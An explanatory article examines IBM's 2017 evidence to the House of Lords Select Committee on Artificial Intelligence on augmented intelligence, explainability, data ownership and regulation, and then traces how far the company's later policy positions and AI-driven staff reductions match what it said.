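# IBM's written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017

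## What was the Lords inquiry, and how did IBM take part?

In 2017 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the United Kingdom's Parliament, was studying the economic, ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The American technology company IBM sent it a document, which the committee accepted as written evidence (a submission that answers a committee's published questions) and filed as AIC0160. IBM wrote about trust, transparency, data ownership and "augmented intelligence", its term for AI designed to extend what people can do while leaving decisions to them. In November 2017 an IBM engineer also gave oral evidence, answering members' questions at a hearing. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018.

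### The committee and its powers

A House of Parliament appoints a select committee from its own members to investigate a subject and report on it. On 27 June 2017, the Lords agreed that a committee on AI was desirable and that it should make recommendations, according to *Tuesday 27th June 2017* (2017) in Hansard, the official record of proceedings. Two days later the House named thirteen members, with Lord Clement-Jones as chairman. The motion in Hansard's *Thursday 29th June 2017* (2017) gave them nine months, until 31 March 2018. On the same day the Lords also appointed committees on citizenship, a 2006 environmental law and political polling.

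The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee. According to UK Parliament's public guide *Select Committees*, a special inquiry committee examines one current issue and finishes within a year, while the Lords' permanent committees cover broad subject areas. UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence appointed by House of Lords* (2017) uses "ad hoc committee", the older term for a special inquiry committee.

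The motion gave the members power to send for persons, papers and records, to appoint specialist advisers, to travel within the United Kingdom and to publish the evidence they took. The power to send for people is limited. According to *Select committees*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for Government, a committee cannot compel ministers, MPs or peers to attend, and the general view is that it cannot enforce a summons on anyone else. Committees rely mostly on goodwill and on witnesses' concern for their reputation. IBM submitted its evidence in response to an open call, not a summons.

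The committee could recommend but not legislate. The government must reply to a committee's report, within two months where possible, but it can reject the committee's proposals. The report appeared on 16 April 2018, and UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is dated 28 June, a little over two months later. According to UK Parliament, the committee ended when it published its report, so it no longer existed when the government replied. A company that gives evidence has no comparable duty to respond, and the procedure does not require it to show years later that it has kept to what it wrote.

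### The call for evidence

The inquiry opened to the public on 19 July 2017. In UK Parliament's *What are the implications of artificial intelligence?* (2017), Lord Clement-Jones asked to hear from anyone with an interest in AI or public policy, and said he wanted "practical and sensible" recommendations. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) gave respondents seven weeks, until 6 September, and asked them for practical examples and their own definitions of AI.

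The call also asked for brief responses. Its first page limits them to six sides of A4, but its last page states only a strong preference for six pages and asks for a one-page summary of anything longer. Nobody had to answer every question, but a respondent who did so within the limit had about half a page for each. This matters when reading any of the evidence, including IBM's, because half a page is enough to state a position and perhaps give an example, but hardly enough to defend the position against objections.

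Each submission became the committee's property and counted as evidence only if the committee accepted it. Accepted evidence would normally go on the committee's website and into the Parliamentary Archives. Acceptance put a document on the record but did not mean that members agreed with its contents or had checked them.

There were eleven questions, and several were broad enough for almost anyone to attempt:

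- the state of AI and its likely course over 5, 10 and 20 years (question 1)
- whether AI deserved the excitement around it (question 2)
- who was gaining most and least from AI and data (question 4)
- whether to improve public understanding of AI (question 5)
- which sectors stood to benefit (question 6)
- the ethical implications in general (question 8)
- what the United Kingdom could learn from other countries and international bodies (question 11)

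The remaining four bear directly on IBM's themes.

Question 3 asked how best to prepare the public for wider use of AI. The committee's suggested topics included jobs, retraining, privacy and data ownership. Data ownership is the idea that data belongs to someone as property does, but it can be unclear who the owner is. For example, the patient, the hospital and the firm whose software reads a hospital scan might each claim some right to it.

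In Question 7, the most pointed of the eleven, the committee asked how to deal with "the data-based monopolies of some large corporations" and with markets in which the leading company takes nearly everything. It also asked how to manage data for the public's benefit. The committee's wording assumed that these monopolies existed. A data monopoly is market power that a company gains from holding data its competitors cannot get. The concern is that this power reinforces itself, because a service with many users collects more data, which improves the service and attracts more users.

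In question 9, the committee asked when a relative lack of transparency in AI systems, or "black boxing", is acceptable and when it should not be permitted. The committee therefore assumed that the answer would vary with the use. In question 10, it asked what role the government should take in AI, and whether and how it should regulate the technology. For a company that sells AI systems, these were the most commercially important questions in the call for evidence, because they concern what a seller must be able to tell people about its product and who sets the rules for selling it.

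### Black boxes, transparency and explanations

Witnesses addressing question 9 wrote of transparency, interpretability and explainability, sometimes interchangeably. The committee's 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, uses "intelligibility" as the umbrella term for how far people can understand an AI system. It describes technical transparency and explainability as two approaches to intelligibility.

A black box is a system whose route from input to output is hard to follow, even for the people who built it. The usual cause is deep learning, a technique that passes data through many layers of simple processing units, with each layer sending signals to the next. The committee's example is a network that takes in the pixels of a picture and labels it "turtle". Its developers could read every number inside such a network and still be unsure whether the label was based on the shell, the flippers or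 the sand in the background.

Technical transparency means that experts can see how a system was built, for example by reading its source code. An auditor who has the code of a program that scores loan applications can work out how the program operates in general, but she can't tell from the code alone why it rejected a particular applicant. The code doesn't contain that applicant's data or a record of how the program processed it.

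Explainability is a system's ability to give the information and logic behind a particular decision. IBM's witness gave an example in a note to his testimony, published in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. In his example, a driverless car pulls over and can report that it detected a siren and an emergency vehicle behind it, that the road was straight, and that it was safe to stop. A passenger can use that explanation without seeing the code. An accident investigator would want much more detail, so an explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another.

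Witnesses disagreed about how intelligible AI systems should have to be. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that machine-learning algorithms are often shorter and simpler than conventional software, and in some respects easier to inspect. Experts from the University of Edinburgh called decisions made through deep learning "completely unintelligible" and proposed licensing critical systems on the results of standard tests, regardless of how they work internally. Other witnesses thought a high degree of intelligibility was necessary in certain fields, including the courts, healthcare, personal loans, insurance, autonomous vehicles and weapons. IBM had customers in several of these fields, including hospitals, banks and insurers.

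### IBM's two appearances

UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* counted 207 pieces at first publication and names IBM among the contributors, along with Microsoft, Fujitsu, the Royal Society and the governments of Canada and Japan. The committee released the evidence on 11 October 2017, one day after academics and journalists had testified in person, according to AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017), a trade-press report. In its final report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence counted 223 pieces of written evidence, and 57 witnesses in 22 oral sessions between October and December. The evidence reference numbers run to at least AIC0247, so they do not show how many pieces there were.

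IBM's submission, about six pages long, was a small part of what members had to read. The company had more of a hearing than most contributors because it also gave oral evidence. The report's list of witnesses gives both its written submission, AIC0160, and the questions at its oral session, QQ 76–84. The report lists no visit to IBM, but members visited two of its rivals, the AI company DeepMind in September and Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge in November. Lord Clement-Jones also had an informal meeting with a Microsoft policy director.

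IBM gave oral evidence on 7 November 2017, at the inquiry's ninth session, which covered AI in dealings between businesses. All thirteen committee members attended. IBM's witness was James Luke, chief technology officer for its public sector business, who had worked on the company's Watson system and introduced himself as an engineer interested in practical application. He appeared with Andrew de Rozairo of SAP, which sells software and data platforms to large companies, and Kriti Sharma of Sage, which supplies about 3 million small and medium-sized businesses.

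Much of the questioning covered jobs, ethics, access to data and the case for an AI regulator, as the July call had, but some of the wording had changed. The call had presented data monopolies as a fact to deal with, while Lord Swinfen asked the three companies whether they believed the monopolisation of training data was a problem.

AIC0160 and the transcript are different kinds of evidence. A company can draft, check and approve a written submission before anyone outside sees it, whereas Luke had to answer on the spot, in public, with members free to press him. Witnesses could later correct the transcript and send in more material, and his driverless-car example is one such addition. The written document is the better guide to IBM's considered corporate position, while the transcript is more useful for seeing how an IBM engineer defended that position under challenge.

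### What IBM sold in 2017

IBM's customers were organisations. In its annual report for 2017, IBM described itself as "an enterprise technology company" and gave its revenue as $79.1 billion. Cloud computing, the supply of computing power, storage and software over a network, brought in $17 billion. The Cognitive Solutions business brought in more than $18 billion. It included Watson, IBM's brand for a family of AI products, but also much else, so the figure does not show Watson's sales alone. IBM's consultants also advised clients on AI and digital strategy.

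IBM said that doctors at more than 150 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology to help identify treatment options, and that the tax-preparation firm H&R Block was using Watson to advise its customers. The company depended heavily on its newer products. In remarks on its third-quarter 2017 results, IBM (2017) reported that its "strategic imperatives", a group of newer lines that included cloud and security, had brought in $34.9 billion in revenue over twelve months, or 45 percent of the company's total.

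A supplier of this sort earns fees from clients who bring their own data, such as medical records or bank transactions. Those clients will hesitate to share it if they fear that the supplier will sell what it learns to a competitor. A promise that they keep their data is therefore part of what the supplier sells. Other companies often give consumers a free service and make money from their data, most obviously through advertising. These companies have the opposite incentive, and stronger rights over data would probably cost them more than they would cost IBM.

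Virginia Rometty, IBM's chief executive, contrasted the company with the "platform giants" in its annual report. She told investors that those giants lacked access to the most valuable data, the 80 percent that nobody can search on the web. Established businesses and institutions owned that data, she wrote, and they were IBM's market. She also wrote that data and the insights from it "belong to their creators". The phrase does not specify who the creator is. A hospital and its patient both create the patient's record, in different senses, so a promise to the hospital does not necessarily cover the patient.

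Many of IBM's clients already answered to financial or medical regulators and needed suppliers whose systems would pass inspection, so IBM could support demands for trustworthy, explainable AI and reasonably hope to win business by doing so. A new law covering all AI was less attractive because it might add duties to much of what the company sold. A fair number of IBM's arguments could have been predicted from its business interests, though that doesn't make them wrong. Question 7, in particular, concerned a problem that IBM could present as belonging to other companies.

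## What did IBM tell the committee?

IBM gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in writing (AIC0160) and through James Luke's testimony on 7 November 2017. The text of AIC0160 was not available for this account, and the catalogue entry for the committee's *Written evidence volume* (2018) gives only a title, document type and date. IBM's arguments below therefore come from the transcript of Luke's testimony and from two passages in the committee's report that cite AIC0160 without quoting it.

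Some of what Luke said was already company policy. In September 2016 Guruduth Banavar, chief science officer of IBM's cognitive computing business, had set out the company's approach to AI ethics in *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*. IBM also sent a House of Commons inquiry evidence, listed as ADM0017 in UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making*.

### What "augmented intelligence" means

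AI had no agreed definition when IBM submitted its evidence. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received dozens of definitions and chose the government's, which covers technologies that can do work for which people would otherwise have to use their own intelligence, such as interpreting images, recognising speech or translating. The committee added that such systems can usually learn or adapt. The definition describes what a machine can do but doesn't specify who acts on the result.

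Luke gave no formal definition of AI. He said people call a problem AI until somebody solves it, and then call it ordinary computing. He also said he wanted people to think less about algorithms and deep learning and more about whole solutions, which involve defining a problem, cleaning the data, testing the system for faults and improving it.

Banavar's paper explicitly states IBM's preference for the term "augmented intelligence". Banavar argued that "artificial intelligence" historically meant machines that replicate human thought, and that there was little commercial or social reason to build them. IBM's systems were supposed to extend human expertise. He also had a public-relations reason for changing the name, because he thought the biggest obstacle to calming public anxiety about AI was "semantic". IBM (2021) still described its principles as a commitment to "augment – not replace"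 human intelligence.

At the Lords hearing, Andrew de Rozairo of SAP spoke of "augmenting human effort". Luke made the same argument with an example from medicine. He said that fifty years ago a cancer specialist might have had one or two hundred papers to review in a year, and now there were thousands. Software that sorts them lets the specialist keep doing the job.

The term is problematic because the same software can augment one worker and replace another. In de Rozairo's example, a finance department matches incoming payments to invoices by hand. Software can propose the matches and leave staff to deal with the exceptions. With the same software, the employer can then choose to give those staff better work or to employ fewer of them.

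Another of his examples was recruitment software. SAP was building AI into it to suggest a shortlist of CVs based on the ones the user had shortlisted before. He said, as a selling point, that users "do not even recognise that it is artificial intelligence". The software fits the description "augmented" because the manager still chooses whom to hire. But the manager may never look at the other applications, in which case the software has in practice rejected those applicants.

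A supplier can influence this through design, by displaying the evidence for a recommendation, making the recommendation easy to overrule and requiring a person to approve it. It can't make a busy hospital or bank give that person enough time to disagree. Lord Clement-Jones asked the three companies whether they expected customers to follow their ethical principles. De Rozairo said SAP could encourage good practice but not mandate it, and confirmed it was not a contractual requirement. Luke said he agreed with his colleagues and described IBM's own project reviews and staff training. On that evidence, "augmented" describes how the supplier intends a system to be used, and the customer decides whether to use it that way.

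### Jobs and skills

Luke was confident about employment. He said that technology had always changed work, as when people left the fields for the factories, but that "we have never seen a reduction in jobs." He expected professionals to have more room for creativity. Banavar had made the same argument about employment in 2016, citing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's view that new technologies had historically raised overall employment.

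Lord Giddens had already put the main difficulty to the witnesses. Manufacturing had once employed about 45 percent of the British labour force and now employed about 12 percent, a fall he attributed mostly to automation. The remaining work was largely white-collar and service work, and AI could automate much of that too, so the fact that displaced workers had found office jobs in the past is less reassuring.

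One of Luke's stories supports Giddens. A major bank wanted a question-answering system, and Luke built a tool in four hours, although he did not know the programming language. He said that a couple of years earlier it would have taken him and a team 12 to 18 months. He told the story to show how accessible the technology had become, but it also shows a very large fall in the labour needed for one project. Cheaper software might create enough new projects to keep everyone employed, but Luke's only evidence for that prediction was the historical record. Even if total employment rose, that would be little comfort to a 55-year-old clerk who had lost their job.

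Luke saw a lack of skills as the main barrier to adopting AI. He gave the example of an insurance company that had seen a new way to underwrite life insurance with AI. The company needed data to find out whether the method would work, but the data would not exist until it had adopted the method. Solving that problem takes people who know how to run an uncertain project. When Baroness Bakewell asked who would do the teaching, Luke said it was up to industry and practitioners. IBM required every employee to complete 40 hours of education a year and had more than 300 AI learning modules.

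That answer works best for IBM's staff and customers. Kriti Sharma of Sage said that 55 percent of small businesses were still using pen and paper, spreadsheets and fragmented data, and she wanted every child to get practical experience of AI at school. Luke's one recommendation to the committee was narrower. He said the country needed people who could build complete systems from many components, a reasonable engineering point that also described what IBM sold.

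### What trust requires

Luke told the Bishop of Oxford, who had asked about ethics, that trust was "critical to the adoption of AI". His case for trusting IBM was mostly about the company's history and practices. He said that IBM was more than a century old and that an unethical company would not have survived that long. He also said that it had published standards on data responsibility, trained every employee each year in business conduct, and once refused a client's request for an AI capability on ethical grounds, though he didn't specify the request.

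Banavar compared trust in AI to trust in a cash machine. People come to trust the machine by using it repeatedly and finding that it records their deposits. He thought companies also needed good practice, including an ethics adviser in product development, extensive field tests before release, and continuing checks, under human oversight, for unwanted behaviour.

The cash machine is a poor comparison for many of the systems that IBM sold. A customer can catch a cash machine's error by checking her balance, but a patient who receives the wrong treatment recommendation may never find out, because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Repeated use can therefore make people more confident in such a system without showing them how reliable it is.

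Julian Huppert, who chaired a panel that reviewed DeepMind's health business, told the committee that a company should demonstrate that it is trustworthy, which is different from building up trust. He credited this more demanding standard to the philosopher Baroness O'Neill. His nine-member panel had a budget, had signed no confidentiality agreement, and had hired its own lawyer and security auditors at DeepMind's expense. It published everything the auditors found. The arrangement was not fully independent, because DeepMind had set it up, but it let outsiders check some of the company's claims. Luke mentioned nothing comparable at IBM.

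Luke also asked whether AI was different from any other new IT system, since ethics should apply to all of them. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had answered that question three weeks earlier. He agreed that AI systems are engineered products, like washing machines, and concluded that safety-critical ones should meet the same standards of provable safety as aircraft autopilots. Unlike washing machines, however, chatbots and care robots can deceive people into believing that a machine cares about them, and he thought this needed special ethical attention.

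### What a system should disclose, and to whom

Lord Hollick reminded Luke that IBM wanted all AI systems to include "explanation-based collateral systems", meaning additional software that explains the main system's decisions. Several witnesses had told the committee that this was impossible, and he asked Luke whether they were wrong.

Luke conceded that when a neural network classifies an image, nobody can at present say why it assigned that label. He added that people often can't explain how they recognise things either. But a working product, he said, combines many components, perhaps including a person, and the product as a whole should be able to produce an explanation of its decision. He made the same distinction in his later note about the driverless car, which can provide a reason for pulling over even if its vision system can't show how it recognised the ambulance.

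This was a retreat from IBM's position in 2016, when Banavar wrote that the algorithms themselves should be as transparent, or at least as interpretable, as possible, and should account for everything from how they read the input to why they made a recommendation. Luke promised this only for the system around the algorithms. His version is more realistic, but it fails where an explanation matters most. If the car mistakes a white van for an ambulance, its report, "I detected an emergency vehicle", correctly explains why it stopped but not why it made the mistake.

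As a partial remedy, Luke proposed in his note that a machine-learning system could retrieve the training images that most closely matched the image it had just processed. An investigator might get a useful clue from finding that the van resembled several ambulances photographed from behind, but she still wouldn't know whether the stripes, the shape or the road had mattered.

Luke did not say who should receive which explanation. Banavar had left much of that to existing rules in each industry, naming the American health privacy law HIPAA and the Basel III standards for banks. Those rules serve regulators and compliance departments. A borrower who wants to know why the bank refused her a loan has different needs, which an audit system designed for the bank may not meet.

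### Who owns the data?

Luke defended commercial data holdings, telling Lord Swinfen that companies invest in data and that there was "nothing wrong with companies doing well" by securing and analysing large datasets. IBM favoured opening data where possible, along with APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another), but it had to respect its customers' commercial interests and individuals' privacy. Luke did not directly answer Lord Swinfen's questions about data monopolies and competition. He called the idea of a national data library interesting but said the difficulty lay in the detail.

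The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited IBM's evidence (AIC0160) when it listed the company among witnesses who "appeared to be broadly satisfied" with the existing mix of private data, individual deals with public bodies and some open data. The same passage includes a stronger argument from the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, that raw data has no intrinsic value and that the idea of "data monopolies" is therefore mistaken. The committee did not attribute that argument to IBM.

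Luke said IBM had published standards on data ownership, but he did not say who owns what. The company's broad answer was Rometty's line in the annual report that data and insights "belong to their creators". Javier Ruiz, policy director of the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, disputed the premise that data can be owned in *Brief for oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee*, his notes for his own appearance before the committee. He wrote that nobody in the United Kingdom can own pure data as property, and cited a 2014 Court of Appeal judgment known as Datateam.

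In that case, *Your Response v Datateam Business Media*, a company managed a magazine publisher's database of subscribers. The two fell out, and the company refused to hand over the database until the publisher paid its fees. It claimed a lien, the right that allows a garage to keep a car until the owner pays for the repair. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because a lien requires possession of a physical thing, and nobody can possess an electronic database in that sense. Lord Justice Floyd said that the law treats the medium that stores information, and the legal rights that information may give rise to, as property, but has never treated the information itself that way.

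The court had to decide only about liens, so Ruiz's summary is broader than the ruling, though the reasoning supports him. He did not conclude that anyone is free to take data. Copyright, contracts, the law of confidence and data protection law all restrict what people can do with it. If a supplier promises a client that "you own your data", the promise is best understood as a contract term not to use, sell or keep the data except as agreed. That term can be valuable. It binds the supplier, and normally only the client can enforce it.

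The supplier's promise does not stop a bank that "owns" its customers' transactions from sharing them with somebody else. The customers' protection comes from data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that was due to take effect in May 2018. The GDPR gives rights to the person whom the data describes, whoever holds the data. But the right to take one's data to another provider covers only data that the person supplied, and only where the holder relies on consent or a contract.

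Removing names does not fully solve the problem. Banavar expected AI to improve privacy through better ways of removing identities from data. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute told the committee that AI was also extremely efficient at identifying people, even after good de-identification. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, was frustrated by the claim that perfect anonymisation does not exist, because anonymisation can still be sufficient. The committee agreed with her for most purposes. The client's ownership of the data does little to protect the individual under any of these views.

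### A worked example: a hospital and a diagnostic system

Suppose an English hospital buys a system that reads scans and suggests whether a patient has cancer. The supplier developed it with records from an American hospital and will improve it with the English hospital's.

An English hospital owns its computers and any paper files, but according to Ruiz, nobody owns the information in them. Under data protection law, the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the records, and the supplier is a processor, which follows the hospital's instructions. Huppert's evidence to the Select Committee said the regulator saw DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free hospital trust in London this way. That project did not use AI, but it shows how such deals can work. The hospital provided data and advice, and received five years' free use of DeepMind's software.

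Ownership of the insight is harder to assign because the word covers several things. The finding that a patient probably has a tumour goes into her record, and the rules for personal data apply to it. A general discovery, such as an early sign of disease that doctors had overlooked, might become a research paper or a patent. The improvement in the software stays inside the model. Ruiz reported that an engineer at a leading AI company had told his organisation that it could not fully share what a system had learned without sharing the whole model. In its contracts with the health service, DeepMind claimed any "Developed IP", which included algorithms, data and know-how. Ruiz objected that hospital data had helped create the value of this IP, and wanted public contracts to reflect that. A hospital could therefore keep all rights to its records and still pay later for software that its patients'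 data had helped improve.

Doctors need to know whether a system works for patients like theirs. Sobia Raza of the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, told the committee that buyers should ask whether a tool was trained on data from 20 people or 20,000, how well those people represent the local population, and whether anyone has tested the tool on that population. Lord Clement-Jones pointed out to Luke that IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on American data from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre. Luke agreed that training data must reflect the place where a system is used, and called this good engineering. He did not say what IBM had done about it for hospitals elsewhere.

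Luke's idea of retrieving similar training images would also help the doctor, because she could compare the scan with earlier cases. But those images are other patients' records from another hospital. Showing them could breach those patients' privacy or the supplier's promise to its American client. Here, IBM's commitment to support decisions with training evidence conflicts with its commitment to keep clients' data secure. A supplier would have to get permission in advance or use examples it was free to show.

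The patient needs less technical detail. They need to know that software contributed to the diagnosis, what the main reasons for it were, how sure the doctor is, and whom to ask for a second opinion. *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a worked explanation of a cancer diagnosis. One of its steps is to translate a system's rationale into easily understood reasons.

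A medical regulator is concerned with all patients, so an explanation meant for one patient would be of little use to it. It needs test results, error rates for different groups, a record of each change to the software and reports of harm. It might approve a system whose individual classifications nobody can explain, provided the test results are good enough.

### Does AI need its own regulation?

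Luke told Lord St John of Bletso that a separate AI regulator was unnecessary because existing industry regulation already dealt with many of the issues and the GDPR was coming. De Rozairo and Sharma agreed. De Rozairo argued that if recruitment software is biased, the problem is bias and not AI, and Sharma doubted that general rules could suit both healthcare and tax. The Select Committee's report also cites AIC0160 for a stronger view, listing IBM among witnesses who warned against undue interference, especially through regulation, and who thought data protection and competition law "more than adequate".

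These claims are separate, because a country can do without an AI regulator and still give its medical or financial regulators new duties. The hospital example supports Luke on the first claim, since Raza said existing methods of assessing medical devices ought to apply to AI tools. It gives less support to the second. Nicola Perrin of Understanding Patient Data, a Wellcome Trust initiative, also preferred regulation sector by sector, but when Lord Clement-Jones asked whether actual regulation was required, she said she thought so.

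Ruiz also saw no need for a new privacy regulator, but he wrote that the GDPR gave people only very limited rights to an explanation, and that the Information Commissioner's remit was too narrow for questions of discrimination, competition or financial abuse. He argued that dividing AI among the existing regulators would leave gaps. He proposed an independent expert body that could advise those regulators, investigate at the public's request, and trigger a formal inquiry by the relevant regulator if a company did not give it enough information.

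## Has IBM kept to what it told the committee?

Much of what IBM told the Lords in 2017 was opinion or prediction. James Luke thought that AI did not need its own regulator, and he expected technology to keep creating work. IBM could change its mind about regulation, or turn out to be wrong about jobs, without breaking a commitment. Its commitments are easier to find in its published principles, which predate its evidence to the Lords and have changed since.

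### What the published principles promise

Virginia Rometty presented IBM's first set of AI principles at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017). The text is in IBM's blog post *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*. IBM promised to build AI that augments human intelligence, to make clear when it was using AI and the main sources of a system's data, and to help people learn the skills to work with AI. It also said that the processes and products in which businesses embedded AI should "remain within human control".

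The Principles for Trust and Transparency followed in 2018, according to IBM's history of its ethics board (IBM, 2024). In an early version, IBM strengthened "augment" to "augment – not replace" and added commitments on data ownership, explanations and testing for bias, but left out the line about human control. The version online in May 2026 mentions newer products but keeps the same three principles in almost the same words.

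By June 2026 IBM was also publishing a vaguer page, an "approach to responsible technology". There IBM says that the purpose of technology is to "augment human capabilities", but omits the words "not replace". It also calls for "responsible data governance", rather than repeating its 2018 promise that data belongs to its creator. IBM has not said that the new page supersedes the 2018 text, so it has not withdrawn anything. But it would be much harder for a client to check whether IBM had been responsible than whether it had used the client's data without permission.

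IBM also set up an AI Ethics Board in 2019 to apply the principles, and now calls it the Responsible Technology Board. Luke had no such board to cite in 2017. The board is internal, unlike the outside panel that reviewed DeepMind's health business.

### From "more than adequate" to new rules

IBM has changed its position most on regulation. In 2018 the committee listed IBM among the witnesses who thought existing data protection and competition law "more than adequate". On 21 January 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), two members of IBM's policy staff, asked for new rules in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*. They also wanted companies to check their systems for bias and potential harm.

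IBM explained what this meant in a reply to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, which had asked for information about algorithms. The reply is undated but cites a report from July 2020. IBM wrote that "requiring appropriate disclosure" should be the default expectation for many companies that create, distribute or sell AI systems. It supported policies that would make companies' responsibilities proportionate to the risk of each application and their role in it. Companies would have to be open about where they used AI and why it reached its conclusions, and would test for bias before and after release. In a policy paper with some of the same wording, IBM (2023) said it was "past time to move from principles to policy".

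IBM kept part of its 2017 position. It told the CMA that no "one-size-fits-all rules" could suit every industry, which is close to what the three companies had told Lord St John of Bletso. The 2023 paper cites polling in which 62 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Europeans preferred "precision regulation" of technology, and fewer than 10 percent in either region wanted broad regulation. The word "precision" probably made that option more appealing. IBM also still wanted a limit on disclosure. It offered its "FactSheets", documents describing an AI model's purpose, performance and data, as an example of good practice, but said they were not meant to reveal proprietary information. Although it was writing to a competition regulator, IBM did not discuss data monopolies, the subject on which Luke had given Lord Swinfen no direct answer.

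By 2023 IBM was also willing to talk about liability. That September its UK research director, Peter Waggett, appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was holding an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records a complaint from Zoë Webster of the telecoms company BT that liability seemed to fall on companies like hers, which deploy a model without knowing what data the developer trained it on. She suggested regulating the use of model cards, which set out how a developer built and tested a model. Waggett agreed with her, and said that developers and deployers must both be accountable and that neither should be immune from liability. When asked whether it mattered if a model was open or closed, he said that it depended.

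IBM changed its position but did not break a promise, because it had never committed to opposing new law. The change also suits the company, since rules graded by risk would leave many business systems lightly regulated, and a duty to document models is cheaper for a supplier that already documents them.

### Did IBM augment its own staff or replace them?

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company expected to suspend or slow hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do. About 26,000 people worked in such roles, and he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 percent of those roles over five years (Ford 2023, *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, Bloomberg). That projection comes to about 7,800 jobs, or 3 percent of IBM's workforce of 260,000 at the time. IBM expected to make part of any reduction by not replacing people who left. It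 then told reporters there was "no blanket hiring 'pause' in place", though it was being very selective about jobs that did not directly involve clients (*IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI*, City A.M.).

Two years later Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that IBM had already used AI to take over the work of several hundred human resources employees, according to *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025). An IBM system called AskHR was handling 94 percent of simple tasks such as holiday requests and pay statements, and another had cut calls and chats to the IT help team by 70 percent. The reductions in routine work seem to have lasted, since a German article, *75 % weniger HR-Tickets* (2026), reports that IBM now handles 75 percent fewer HR requests than in 2016.

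Krishna said in defence that total employment had gone up because the savings paid for more programmers, salespeople and marketing staff. The published totals are consistent with this. Shibu, citing IBM's 2024 annual report, gives 270,300 employees, about 4 percent more than Ford's figure for May 2023. But a global total can also rise through acquisitions, and it doesn't show whether anyone from human resources got one of the new jobs. SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, pointed out that IBM did not say when it had made the cuts. Without dates, nobody outside the company can match the jobs lost to the jobs created.

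Whether this breaks the principle depends on what "augment, not replace" applies to. The 2018 text promises to augment "human intelligence" and encourages governments to support retraining, but it does not guarantee anyone's job. Luke's claim that technology had never reduced the number of jobs was about the whole economy, so a few hundred posts at one employer neither confirm nor refute it. On a strict reading, IBM kept its word. But an HR employee who read that IBM's AI would augment people, not replace them, could fairly have drawn a different conclusion, and IBM had chosen the slogan partly to calm public anxiety.

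IBM has also stretched the term in its own guidance. IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), a paper from its ethics board, states that every AI system the company develops or deploys is designed to augment human intelligence, not replace it. One of the ten measures of augmentation it suggests is cost savings, including on labour. The paper also warns that augmenting one worker can make a colleague's tasks obsolete. An employer could therefore cut staff and record the result as successful augmentation.

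The same paper moves away from the idea that people keep the decision. In one case, a European bank used AI to detect fraudulent transfers, which greatly reduced the number of false alerts. The clerks still felt overwhelmed and missed a lot of fraud, so IBM conceded that the system had not augmented their intelligence. The bank then used another IBM product to compare the clerks with the models. The comparison showed that the models should take some decisions without routine human checks, because the clerks were very unlikely to spot the 0.1 percent of alerts that mattered. IBM argues that decisions made by AI alone may, "paradoxically", augment human performance, since people can spend their time where they are more useful. That may well be right for fraud alerts, but it differs from IBM's original claim.

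Another case shows what can go wrong when people do make the decision themselves. An investment bank used AI to remove 30 percent of its irrelevant money-laundering alerts and to sort the rest by risk. Analysts checked the ratings carefully at first, but after a few months they were following them blindly. IBM deserves some credit for publishing an example that counts against its own slogan.

In a survey IBM published in September (IBM, 2026), 71 percent of HR chiefs named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI as the most essential skill in the workforce, but only 29 percent of employees ranked judgment as important. Augmentation depends on workers' ability to oversee AI, so IBM's own survey gives some reason to doubt that workplaces are ready for it. IBM's clients also want savings. In an August interview with the trade magazine CRN, Krishna listed doing the same or more work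 with fewer people among the things customers need help with (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*).

### How open is IBM about its models?

In 2017 Luke promised explanations from a product as a whole, but not from the neural network inside it. In its reply to the CMA, IBM specified who should get which explanation, which Luke had not done. It wrote that a doctor might want to see similar cases, while a rejected loan applicant would want to know the main reasons and what she could do to change the decision. IBM had released free software, AI Explainability 360, with different methods for different audiences.

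Waggett was less cautious than Luke. He told the Lords that transparency would help ensure that IBM was "not using black-box approaches to some of these capabilities", and that the company did not release technology to the public unless it "fully" understood the consequences. No developer of language models could easily meet that standard. Webster, sitting beside him, said the models were to a certain extent black boxes and that even their engineers were surprised by how well they could work.

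Waggett's position on data was stronger. As a doctoral student he had used the ozone layer to calibrate his sensors, and he missed the ozone hole because the database threw out any reading that wasn't constant. He concluded that you have to understand your data before you use it. Baroness Harding asked whether language models were therefore flawed, given that nobody knew what had gone into them. Waggett replied that IBM did understand the data in the systems it built and delivered to clients.

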